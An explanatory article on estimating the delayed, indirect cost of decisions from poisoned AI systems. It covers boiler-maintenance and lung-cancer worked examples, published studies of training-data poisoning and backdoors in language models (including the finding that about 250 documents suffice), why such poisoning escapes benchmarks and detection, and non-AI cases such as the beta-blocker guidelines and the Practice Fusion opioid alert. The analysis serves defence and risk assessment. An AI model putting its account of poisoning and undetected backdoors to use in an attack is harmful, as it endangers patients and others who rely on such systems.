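# Estimating the cost of poisoned AI decisions when the harm is delayed and indirect

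## What is being estimated, and why it is hard

Poisoning an AI system means deliberately corrupting the data, feedback, stored memory or retrieved documents it relies on, so that its outputs change. Sometimes the harm is immediate, as when a tampered fraud filter lets a stolen card through. Often, an altered output leads a doctor, a lender or a repair crew to act differently, and the resulting injury, default or breakdown comes months or years later. Estimating the cost of such decisions means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the tampering, and nobody can observe the second outcome. The methods come from causal statistics, insurance and the law of damages, and even careful estimates tend to have wide ranges.

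### How a poisoned decision turns into a loss

A hypothetical company services heating boilers in rented buildings. A model uses each boiler's repair history to advise the property manager to inspect it this year or leave it. Someone with access to the records relabels past breakdowns of one make of boiler as routine visits. The next version of the model, trained on those records, rates that make safer than it is. For some boilers, the advice changes from "inspect" to "leave", and some managers follow it. Two years later, more of those boilers fail than otherwise would have, and tenants, landlords and insurers bear the cost.

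The causal chain runs from the manipulation to a changed output, then to someone's action, the outcome, and the loss. A decision is corrupted if the same system would have decided differently without the tampering. Most of the poisoned model's advice is not corrupted in this sense, because a clean model would have given the same advice.

Attackers can poison more than training records. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes attacks on pretraining text from attacks on later stages. Pretraining text is the huge body of writing a language model first learns from. An outsider can poison it by publishing web pages, and 250 documents may be enough, according to a study that Anand (2026) cites in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*. Attacks on later stages require more access. Their targets include the sample instructions used to tune a model, the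 human ratings that steer it towards preferred answers, and the memory or document store of an agent, a system that takes actions as well as producing text. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, also points to models that keep learning from new transactions and to outside data feeds such as credit references.

MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, describes how tampering with an AI assistant's memory can carry over into future chat sessions. Microsoft (2026) found companies already planting instructions in assistants' memory so that the assistants would recommend the companies.

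Definitions of "poisoning" vary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, limits the term to the training stage and classes tampered retrieved content as indirect prompt injection. A wider sense that covers both suits a cost estimate better, because a missed boiler inspection costs the same whichever input someone tampered with.

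### The loss as a product of five factors

The clean outcome is what would have happened to the same people if nobody had corrupted the system. Each person's loss is the value of the clean outcome minus the value of the actual one, and the total loss is the sum over everyone affected, including tenants who never saw the model's advice. An untampered model would also miss some failing boilers, so the total excludes losses from those failures.

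In a laboratory one can run both versions. Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, did so for tampered agent memory, subtracting the loss in the clean run from the loss in the poisoned run, and showed that equally successful attacks can cause unequal losses. Outside the laboratory nobody can do the subtraction person by person, so an estimator multiplies averages:

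expected loss = number of decisions × share changed × share acted on × added chance of harm × value of the harm ÷ (1 + r)^t

Expected loss is the average loss over all possible results, weighted by probability. The last term discounts for time, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the harm. The example below calculates the product with made-up figures for the boilers.

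| Factor | Meaning | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Pieces of advice the model gave while the corruption lasted | 200,000 |
| Share changed | Advice that differs from what a clean model would have given | 2%, or 4,000 boilers |
| Share acted on | Changed advice that a manager followed | 30%, or 1,200 skipped inspections |
| Added chance of harm | Rise in the chance of a breakdown after a skipped inspection | From 5% to 15%, or 120 extra breakdowns |
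| Value of the harm | Average cost of one breakdown | €8,000, or €960,000 in all |

Discounting reduces a future loss to its value today. At 3% a year, €960,000 two years away is worth about €905,000 now. The reduction is much larger over long periods. A loss of €1,000 thirty years away is worth €412 today at 3% and €131 at 7%. For slow harms, the choice of rate can therefore change the estimate more than any measurement of the AI system does. Where the harm is illness or death, that choice is partly an ethical one.

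Each factor applies only to the cases that survive the previous one. The share acted on, for example, is the share of *changed* advice that managers follow. Managers might follow 80% of the model's advice in general and still reject advice to leave alone a boiler they know is failing. The factors may also be correlated. If managers skip inspections mostly on their oldest boilers, the added chance of harm in those cases is higher than the average for all boilers, and multiplying the averages gives too low an estimate. An attacker can create such a pattern deliberately, while random software faults would produce it only by coincidence.

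### Why the factors are hard to measure

The share of decisions that the poisoning changed is hard to estimate because the company's logs record the advice the model gave but not the advice a clean model would have given. If engineers kept the old model, the inputs and an untouched copy of the training records, they can train a clean model, rerun the decisions and count the differences. If the system retrains every night, they have hundreds of versions to reconstruct. A language model can also give different answers to the same question on two runs, so some of the differences between a poisoned and a clean rerun are due to chance. The engineers would have to run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

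People decide whether to act on an AI system's output, and their behaviour is hard to predict from the output alone. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reviewed more than 200 incidents and identified six mechanisms of harm, including attacks on AI systems and failures of human oversight. She notes that several can operate at once. Those two mechanisms both operate in the boiler case, since the loss requires a tampered model and a manager who lets the bad advice pass. It would be a mistake to treat the manager as an independent safety check with a fixed success rate, because an attack can also affect the manager's judgement. The security organisation OWASP (2025) lists attacks on AI agents in which polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions. The share of recommendations that managers act on may also change over time, because managers who notice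 a few odd ones will trust the model less. A single average over the whole period hides this change.

Two delays matter. Outcome lag is the time between a corrupted decision and the harm it causes, which is two years for the boilers. Detection delay is the time between the start of the corruption and its discovery. Suppose an audit finds the relabelled records after one year. The last corrupted advice went out the day before the audit and leads to a breakdown two years later, so losses can keep appearing until three years after the tampering began. On the day of discovery, no extra boilers have failed, so an estimate based on visible damage would be zero. The company still has time to inspect the 1,200 boilers, which would replace most of the loss with the smaller cost of inspection. If it had waited for breakdowns to reveal the problem, the detection delay would have been at least two years,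 and there would have been at least twice as many corrupted decisions.

The detection delay depends on the kind of poisoning. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy. Attacks that change only a small set of chosen cases are much harder to defend against. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off and that leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. A lender or a hospital that watches only average accuracy could run such a model for years without noticing. FINOS warns that in finance the effects may stay hidden until a major failure or a regulator's intervention.

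When the harm does arrive, it looks like harm from other causes. If 5% of all 200,000 boilers fail in a normal period, that makes 10,000 breakdowns. Chance alone moves this number up or down by about 100, so an extra 120 would hardly stand out. But if the company learned that the tampering concerned one make, of which it services 10,000, it would expect 500 breakdowns in that make, give or take 22. The extra 120 would bring the total to 620, far outside that range. The same loss is easier to detect when the company knows which cases the attacker targeted. Even then, a cold winter or a bad batch of valves could explain the excess, so the company would want to compare the make with similar boilers in the same buildings.

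One model may also serve many organisations. Hoffmann distinguishes a system's developer from its deployer and its users, giving the example of an insurance company whose customers talk to a chatbot that OpenAI built for it. The developer can examine the model but rarely learns what happened to the customers, and the insurer knows only about its own claims. The same difficulty arises when organisations share a data feed but not a model.

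Sharing a model changes how losses are counted, and it also makes firms more likely to suffer them at the same time, which the expected loss does not show. If 100 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing €1 million to poisoning, their combined expected loss is €1 million a year whether or not they use the same model. If their systems are independent, six or more firms suffer a loss in the same year only about once in 2,000 years. If they all rely on one model that fails for everyone together, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 suffer a loss at once, at a total cost of €100 million.

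### How errors grow when factors multiply

Suppose an estimator knows each of the five factors only to within a factor of 3, so the true value may be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. On the log scale, the combined error is therefore √5 (about 2.24) times the error in one factor, rather than 5 times. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 3^2.24, or about 12. For the boilers, the estimate of €905,000 becomes a range from roughly €78,000 to €10.6 million.

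That result depends on the errors partly cancelling. If all five are in the same direction, the factor is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243, and the range runs from under €4,000 to about €220 million. Perfect correlation among the errors is unlikely, but some correlation is normal. One expert may make all five guesses and be too optimistic in each. An attacker who picks dangerous cases and hides well raises both the added chance of harm and the number of decisions.

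Even knowing one of the five factors exactly would only cut the independent-error figure from 12 to 9. Improving the estimate of the least certain factor helps more. If four are known to within a factor of 3 and the fifth only to within a factor of 10, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 24. Narrowing the fifth to within a factor of 3 halves that.

Multiplying five best guesses understates the expected loss. The product, €905,000, is close to the middle of the range, so the true loss is as likely to be above it as below. The expected loss is an average, and high results raise it more than low results reduce it. If the true loss is ten times the estimate, it exceeds the estimate by about €8.1 million; if it is a tenth, it falls short by only about €0.8 million. If each factor-of-3 range covers nine chances in ten and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected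 loss is about three times the product of the best guesses. An insurer who based premiums on €905,000 would lose money over many such policies.

### Forecasting a loss and attributing one

The same formula serves two tasks that need different evidence. A forecast, made before anything has gone wrong, estimates how much the company would lose if someone poisoned its model. For a yearly budget, the forecast must also include the chance of such an attack, and good counts of past attacks are lacking. Attribution, done after breakdowns have occurred, estimates how much of the loss was due to the corrupted decisions.

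Statisticians call the first kind of question one about the effects of causes and the second one about the causes of effects. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) reports the statistician Paul Holland's view that statistical analysis is better suited to the first. It also mentions a legal dispute of the second kind, over whether the cholesterol drug Lipitor caused a person's diabetes. Trials can measure how often a drug leads to diabetes, but they cannot show whether it caused a particular patient's diabetes.

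The boilers pose the same problem. Of the 1,200 that were not inspected, 180 (15%) fail, and 60 (5%) would have failed even after an inspection. The excess is 120 failures, but no engineer can tell which of the 180 they are. If the uninspected boilers were otherwise like the rest, the chance that the skipped inspection caused any given failure is at least 120 in 180, or two in three. An insurer covering the whole fleet can use the total, but a tenant suing over one flooded flat has only that probability to rely on.

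Attributing a loss also requires deciding how far back to trace its causes. *Variable importance without impossible data* points out that a cause may itself be the effect of an earlier cause. Suppose a boiler fails because a manager skipped an inspection on a model's advice. The model learned from relabelled records, which someone could alter because the access controls were weak. The size of the loss does not determine which of these causes it should be attributed to.

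### When adding up harms misleads

The product formula calculates the total as a plain sum of expected individual losses. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *Quantifying Harm* that such a sum can give the wrong answer even when every number in it is correct.

They first define harm for one person with no uncertainty. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than both a default and the outcome an alternative action would have caused. The amount of harm is the gap between the actual outcome and the lower of those two, and it is never less than zero. The default is what the person could reasonably expect. For example, a waiter who receives the customary tip is not harmed, even if the diner could have given more. The obvious next step is to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results.

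Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample with two policies for a population of 100,000. Each policy causes one unit of harm to 1,000 people and none to anyone else, so the total harm is equal. One policy harms people at random, while the other harms only members of one identifiable group, such as poor African Americans. Beckers and colleagues expect us to feel quite differently about the two, and they propose a measure that reflects this difference. Someone lists in advance the groups that a policy should not burden disproportionately, and a fixed penalty is added to the total whenever the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a set margin. The list, the penalty and the margin are all judgements that data cannot supply.

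The objection is stronger for poisoning than for ordinary error. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that corrupt a model's output for an entire subpopulation with relatively few poisoned samples. If the affected make of boiler is installed mostly in one housing association's flats, most of the 120 breakdowns fall on that association's tenants. The €960,000 is still the right figure for an insurer's reserves, but a regulator would also need to know how the loss is spread.

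A related dispute is over what an action should be compared with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against one fixed default action. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment harms nobody, and the second harms the 10% of patients who die from it but would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues also compare each treatment with the other, and find that the first harms 16% of patients and the second harms 20%. Richens and colleagues object that this forces a comparison with the best possible action in every case. The reply is that, with no treatment as the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody.

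The fixed default seems to fit poisoned decisions better, because the clean system's decision is a natural baseline and the aim is to isolate what the tampering added. The drawback is that this leaves out any harm the clean system would have done anyway.

The two ways of counting also give different totals when tampering accidentally helps someone. Inspections occasionally damage a boiler, so skipping one can spare a boiler. The 120 extra breakdowns might be 120 boilers lost and none spared, or 150 lost and 30 spared. Comparing average breakdown rates gives 120 in both cases, while counting the boilers lost without subtracting those spared gives 120 in the first case and 150 in the second.

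## Poisoned medical models: from training text to patient harm

Someone could plant false medical text where the developers of a language model will collect it. To harm a patient, the text has to reach the training set, change the model's answers, change a doctor's decision and worsen the patient's health before anyone notices. Researchers have measured some of the early steps in laboratories, but they rely mostly on judgement for the later ones. Any estimate of the harm is therefore a product of a few measurements and several guesses.

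### How much false text changes a model's answers

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published an experiment in *Nature Medicine* testing how little false text it takes to make a language model give harmful medical answers. They altered the Pile, a public collection of text that developers often use to train language models. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they picked 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of these fields with misinformation. The models they trained on the altered text gave more harmful answers, even on medical subjects unrelated to the false material.

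When the team reduced the false text to 0.001% of the training data, harmful answers still rose by 4.8%, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Carew, in a digest for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, meaning that if the false text had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in 26 experiments. Assuming a two-sided test and bell-shaped errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 9.3%, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain by a factor of about 30.

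Artsi and colleagues do not specify whether the 4.8% is an increase relative to the clean models' rate or a difference in percentage points. If clean models answer harmfully 10% of the time, a relative rise of 4.8% means about 5 extra harmful answers per 1,000, while a rise of 4.8 points means 48. The prompts were also adversarial, designed to draw out harmful answers, so neither number is the rate a hospital would see in ordinary use.

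The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares medical phrases in a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone, the team's own institution, reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content. Artsi and colleagues report that about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. That proportion depends on how common harmful passages are. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the screen must have flagged about a fifth of the harmless ones. In a clinic where 100 of 10,000 passages are harmful, the same screen would catch 92 of them and also flag about 2,000 harmless ones. Checking those harmless passages is part of the cost of defending against poisoning.

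Alber and colleagues measured false text as a share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that at least some attacks depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, is the source of the 250-document figure. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

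The planted behaviour was harmless. After a trigger phrase the model produced gibberish, which any doctor would notice. The result helps to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, because a bigger training set does not dilute the poison, but it does not help to estimate the cost of a successful attack. The number also may not be the same for other models and behaviours. In experiments with gibberish and unwanted switches of language in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), sensitivity to poisoning varied with model size and changed during training.

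Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour survives the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) did, with a different kind of poison, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They added very small amounts of text favouring one company over a rival, such as one aircraft maker over another, to the models' training data, and then tuned the models on ordinary instructions. About 40% of the poison's effect remained after tuning in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. For these two larger models, using the effect measured before tuning as an estimate of the effect after tuning would overstate it more than sixfold.

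Hospitals may not be able to count on the same result with medical text, because TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not fix Alber and colleagues' models. False medical claims may be harder to remove than a preference for a company, or the tuning may have differed. The safest course for an estimator is to measure the effect in the finished model.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

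A changed answer does harm only if it changes a decision. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how closely changes in answers are connected to changes in decisions. They trained eight models on false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and a matching copy of each on the true statements. The models then answered questions in a guessing game, in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards with city names. The rule uses the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four named cities. Because the rule is fixed, the pick can change only if the answers do.

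On direct questions, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with the truthfully trained copies. The game's design explains part of this gap, because the rule can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the gap also appears in single answers. On a question that separates the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, against 27% to 29% for clean models. Using the direct answers as the share of decisions changed would have overstated that share by a factor of 7 to 58, depending on the model.

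Direct questions can also miss damage. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the number of false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. Poisoning also caused mistakes that nobody had planted. With Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the rule picked the false capital 10.3 percentage points more often and a wrong card of any kind 26.4 points more often, so counting only the error an attacker intended would miss more than half of the damage.

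The truthfully trained copies were essential for interpreting a separate test of general knowledge. One poisoned model scored 4.39 points lower than the model it started from. Its truthful copy lost only 0.31 points less, a difference that could be chance, so most of the decline came from the extra training rather than the false statements. A hospital that compared a poisoned model with last year's version could similarly overstate the effect of the poisoning by a factor of 14.

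Further training on the true facts only partly repaired the models. They again gave the right capitals, but their decisions in the game did not recover. If medical models behave the same way, losses could continue even after the models pass every direct test of the facts.

*When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* tests language models on a task closer to patient care than guessing capitals: telling genuine clinical guidelines from tampered ones. Some of the tampered versions lacked a drug warning or an allergy note, or gave a wrong dose. In 2,984 of 5,332 such cases (56%), the models chose the potentially harmful version, slightly worse than a coin toss. This figure doesn't measure how often patients would be harmed, because in a real hospital most guidelines are genuine and a doctor usually reviews the model's output before it affects a patient.

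How much protection the doctor provides is unclear. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on diagnostic cases, some with a language model and some without. The model alone was right 90% of the time, yet the physicians who had it were no more accurate than the others. The trial did not include a poisoned model, but doctors who ignore much of a good model's advice might ignore bad advice too. The model did influence the physicians who had it, though, as they tended to settle on shorter lists of possible diagnoses.

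### How long the poisoning might last

The number of corrupted decisions depends on how long the poisoning goes undetected, and there is even less evidence about that delay. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight hypothetical attacks on medical systems. For each attack, they estimated how long detection would take and rated their confidence in the scenario.

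| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling of operating rooms | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Pneumonia detection in medical images | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Medication advice from a language model | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Pathology model that many hospitals train together | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Vendor's model in use at 50–200 institutions | More than 1 year | Medium |
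| Patient records, through staged visits | More than 1 year, or never | Low |
| Intensive-care triage in a crisis | More than 1 year | Low |
| Allocation of donor organs | 3–5 years | Low |

Abtahi and colleagues say that they estimated these delays by expert judgement and that none of the scenarios describes a documented incident. A "medium" rating means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and a "low" rating means that the researchers extrapolated with significant uncertainty. None of the eight scenarios has a high rating. All three with low ratings have delays of more than a year, so the delays that would add most to a cost estimate tend to have the least support.

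The reasoning behind the delays is more useful than the numbers, because a hospital can check whether similar reasons apply to its own systems and make its own estimate. For donor organs, Abtahi and colleagues point out that the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year, that a poor match may take years to show in survival figures, and that nobody could ethically test a suspect system by allocating organs badly on purpose.

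### A worked example: missed lung cancers

Abtahi and colleagues begin their article with another hypothetical case. Someone with routine access poisons the training images for a hospital network's radiology model, which then starts to miss early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The errors look like existing inequalities in health care, so nobody investigates until a review of patient outcomes years later. Abtahi and colleagues do not estimate the cost of this case. The calculation below does, but **all of its inputs are invented**.

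The network takes 200,000 chest scans a year, and 0.8% of them, or 1,600, show lung cancer. The targeted group accounts for 20% of these cancers, or 320. The poisoned model's miss rate for this group is 30 percentage points higher than a clean model's, so it misses 96 more cancers. Radiologists who read the same scans catch half of those, which leaves 48 delayed diagnoses a year.

A delayed diagnosis can shorten a patient's life, so a natural way to measure the harm is in life-years, or years of life lost. Some patients lose nothing because their tumour grows slowly, and others lose decades. If the average loss is 3 life-years per delayed diagnosis, the yearly harm is 144 life-years, or €7.2 million at €50,000 per life-year. If the poisoning goes undiscovered for two years, the total is €14.4 million. This leaves out the extra cost of treating advanced cancer. It also counts future life-years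 at full value, while discounting at 3% a year would reduce the value of a life-year lost ten years from now by about a quarter.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Total cost (€ million) | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans per year | 200,000 | 180,000–220,000 | 13.0–15.8 | The network's own records |
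| Share with cancer | 0.8% | 0.6–1.0% | 10.8–18.0 | Records, after follow-up |
| Targeted group's share of cancers | 20% | 10–30% | 7.2–21.6 | Records, once the target is known |
| Extra misses by the model | 30 points | 10–70 points | 4.8–33.6 | Laboratory tests on other images |
| Extra misses that radiologists fail to catch | 50% | 20–80% | 5.8–23.0 | Trials with unpoisoned models only |
| Life-years lost per delay | 3 | 1–6 | 4.8–28.8 | Patient records, not experiments |
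| Value of a life-year | €50,000 | €30,000–€100,000 | 8.6–28.8 | A policy choice |
| Time to discovery | 2 years | 6 months–5 years | 3.6–36.0 | Expert judgement |

Time to discovery affects the total most. The total ranges from about €32,000 with every input at its low end to about €1.1 billion with every input at its high end, though neither extreme is likely.

The upper limit of 70 points for extra misses comes from laboratory experiments summarised by Abtahi and colleagues. In these experiments, poisoned image models misbehaved on 70% to 95% of the images that contained the attacker's trigger, which was a particular visual pattern. A model would probably respond less reliably to a demographic group, because people in the same group do not look alike on a scan. No experiment in the review measured extra missed cancers in patients.

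The radiologists' share depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a radiologist reads every scan and the model gives a second opinion, many of the extra misses will be tumours that a person can see easily, so an estimate of half may be too pessimistic. If the hospital uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist looks at, nobody reads the missed ones and all 96 diagnoses come late. Researchers could measure the share without endangering anyone by giving radiologists old scans with known outcomes, together with the output of a deliberately poisoned model, and counting the cancers they miss.

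Researchers can't run such an experiment for life-years, because it would mean delaying treatment on purpose. They have to compare cancer patients diagnosed early with those diagnosed late, and the two groups differ in other ways. Survival is also counted from diagnosis, so early detection lengthens it even for patients who die on the same date as they would have otherwise. Subtracting the late group's survival time from the early group's would therefore exaggerate the loss.

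The time to discovery can be estimated partly from statistics. Suppose that even with a clean model, doctors would overlook 10% of cancers at the first scan. In the targeted group, that is 32 missed cancers a year, give or take 5, and the poisoning would raise the number to 80. As with the boilers, the excess is clear once someone counts the targeted group separately, and here a few months of scans would be enough to show it.

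Hospitals would typically learn that the model had missed a cancer only at the patient's next scan or when symptoms appeared. The pattern is also harder to see when the data is divided among hospitals. In a network of 20 hospitals of equal size, each would normally expect one or two missed cancers a year in the targeted group and would see four with the poisoned model. Few hospitals would investigate that increase. The detection delay therefore depends largely on whether anyone pools the records and sorts them by group. Abtahi and colleagues expect privacy law to discourage such comparisons, although they think hospitals can overcome the practical obstacles. If the harm is €7.2 million a year, finding the problem after 18 months instead of five years would avoid about €25 million of harm.

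### The beta-blocker death toll

Graf and colleagues estimated that a planted text has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training set. They found that 3.4% of web pages were open to such text, that 71.9% of the texts on those pages survived extraction, and that 5.5% of those passed the developers' filters. They could multiply these rates because each applied to what the previous step had left. Estimates of harm to patients are harder to build this way because the rates usually come from different groups of people.

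A dispute in cardiology, which did not involve AI, shows how wrong the result can be. Corrupted data changed medical advice, and that advice may have led to deaths. European guidelines recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for some patients before surgery, partly because of the DECREASE trials led by the Dutch researcher Don Poldermans. Investigators later discredited the trials after finding problems that ranged from missing consent forms to fabricated data. A *New England Journal of Medicine* blog (NEJM, 2013) reported that Poldermans had also chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines.

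In 2013 a British group led by Darrel Francis pooled the nine remaining trials. Of 5,264 patients on beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of 5,265 on a placebo. The risk of death was 27% higher with the drug. From this the group estimated that the guidelines might have caused up to 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, which The BMJ reported in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths*. But Francis said that nobody could reliably assess the true extent of the damage, according to NEJM.

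In January 2014 Francis and his colleague Graham Cole published a much larger figure for Europe in the *European Heart Journal*: about 800,000 deaths in five years. Retraction Watch's *Quickest withdrawal ever?* (2014) includes a reader comment, evidently by Cole and Francis, that lists the factors:

- 40 million operations a year in Europe
- a death rate of 1.9% after surgery, from data for one country
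- 0.21, the proportion of deaths that would not have occurred without the drug

The last factor follows from the pooled trials. If patients on the drug die 1.27 times as often as others, then 0.27 of every 1.27 deaths among them, or 21%, are due to the drug. Multiplying the factors gives about 160,000 deaths a year.

The journal removed the article within 48 hours. Its editor-in-chief, Thomas Lüscher, said the article contained scientific statements that needed peer review, which the handling editor had bypassed. He did not say that the number was wrong. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) likewise describes a retraction for peer review and revision. Cole and Francis replied that they had only multiplied three published numbers and that other estimates were possible.

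The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every surgical patient in Europe started taking beta-blockers because of the guidelines. The 21% applies to patients who start the drug before surgery, and Cole and Francis applied it to deaths after all operations. Vaishnava, Chopra and Eagle (2014), in *Perioperative Beta-Blockade*, objected that doctors often do not follow guidelines. If one patient in ten had started the drug because of the guidelines, and those patients had an average risk of dying, the toll would be 16,000 a year. Some doctors would also have prescribed it even without the discredited trials, and the resulting deaths do not belong in the total either.

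A reader of Retraction Watch also pointed out that the trials concerned major surgery or patients at higher risk. If 20% of operations are major and half of those patients are at high risk, the reader argued, the toll falls tenfold. This correction is probably too large, because the high-risk tenth of patients die more often than others. If they account for half of all deaths after surgery, the toll falls by half, to 80,000 a year.

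The 27% was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 60%. Using those limits in the same calculation gives a range of about 7,500 to 285,000 deaths a year. One trial, POISE, supplied 8,351 of the patients and dominated the result. Vaishnava and colleagues pointed out that POISE gave patients a high dose a few hours before surgery, whereas doctors more commonly start the drug weeks ahead. The trial may therefore have measured the risk of a treatment that few patients receive.

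Even the direction of the effect was in dispute. Vaishnava and colleagues cited a study of about 140,000 patients at US veterans' hospitals, in which beta-blocker use was associated with a 27% lower risk of death among patients with at least two cardiac risk factors. The study was not a randomised trial, so the patients who received the drug may have differed from the rest in other ways, and it cannot overturn the trials by itself. But if beta-blockers as doctors normally use them save lives, the discredited trials might have prevented some deaths. The range around a product does not capture this possibility, because multiplying or dividing an estimate by 12 never changes its sign.

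The lung-cancer estimate is more secure in this respect, because missing a cancer rarely helps a patient, although some tumours would never have caused harm. It also includes a factor for what doctors do with the model's output, which the European calculation lacked. But its inputs would come from equally mixed sources: the network's scan records, laboratory tests on other images, and survival data from patients elsewhere. Before multiplying them, an estimator would need to check that each applies to the people in the targeted group whose cancers the poisoned model missed.

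The guidelines also took a long time to change. Doubts about Poldermans's work became public at the end of 2011. In August 2014, Cole and Francis (2014) were still complaining in the *BMJ* that the European guidelines had been slow to change, and calling for a way to amend such advice rapidly. A year earlier, Francis's group had proposed that every guideline name people who commit to retracting it immediately if its advice turns out to be harmful. A hospital that discovered its model was poisoned would face the same problem, because the harm would continue until someone withdrew the model. In the lung-cancer example, each month between discovery and withdrawal adds four delayed diagnoses.

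## The Practice Fusion opioid alert: comparing doctors who saw it with doctors who did not

Estimates of beta-blocker deaths varied so widely partly because nobody had measured how much the guidelines changed what doctors prescribed. Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, measured how an alert promoting opioids in American medical software changed prescribing. Their method, difference-in-differences, uses doctors with other software to estimate what the exposed doctors would have prescribed without the alert. This gives a usable estimate of the extra prescriptions, but Li and Zhou could not link them to individual cases of addiction or death.

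### How an opioid maker paid for an alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. Drug companies paid it to create alerts that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open. In autumn 2013, Practice Fusion began discussing a pain alert with an opioid maker that prosecutors called "Pharma Co. X" and that *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* identifies as Purdue Pharma. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, the early talks included a tool to check patients for a history of substance abuse. The companies dropped that idea and designed an alert to sell more extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones.

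The contract, for which Purdue paid $959,700, took effect on 1 March 2016, and the alert ran from 6 July 2016 until spring 2019. The alert first prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10. If the patient scored four or more twice within a few months, or had chronic pain, further messages prompted the doctor to complete a questionnaire and choose a treatment from a menu. The menu listed extended-release opioids on an equal footing with physical therapy and milder painkillers. Two weeks after the contract took effect, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines advising doctors to start with immediate-release opioids if they prescribed any. Staff at both companies read the guidelines but left them out of the alert.

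The alert was rule-based clinical decision support (the "CDS" in Li and Zhou's title) and used fixed thresholds rather than machine learning. The vendor wrote the biased rule itself, so nobody poisoned any data. But the steps from the doctor's decision to the harm are the same as in a poisoning case.

Both companies forecast the alert's effect. Practice Fusion expected Purdue to gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in sales. Purdue's staff expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and the company to earn back about twice its $1 million, according to the criminal charges filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2020). Practice Fusion's forecast works out to at least $3,000 in sales per patient and Purdue's to about $90, although not all of the 22,500 would have taken Purdue's brands. Although these were the people who knew the alert best, Purdue's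 staff expected about eight times as many patients as Practice Fusion did and at most a quarter of the sales.

### What prosecutors reported about prescribing

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared during 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients to 97,000 healthcare providers. By spring 2019 it had appeared more than 230 million times. The U.S. Department of Justice states that physicians wrote "hundreds of thousands" of extended-release prescriptions after an alert, and that the alert caused "tens of thousands" of additional ones. Prosecutors based the second figure on a higher prescribing rate among providers who received the alert than among those who did not. Practice Fusion admitted the higher rate, but the facts it admitted do not include a figure for additional prescriptions.

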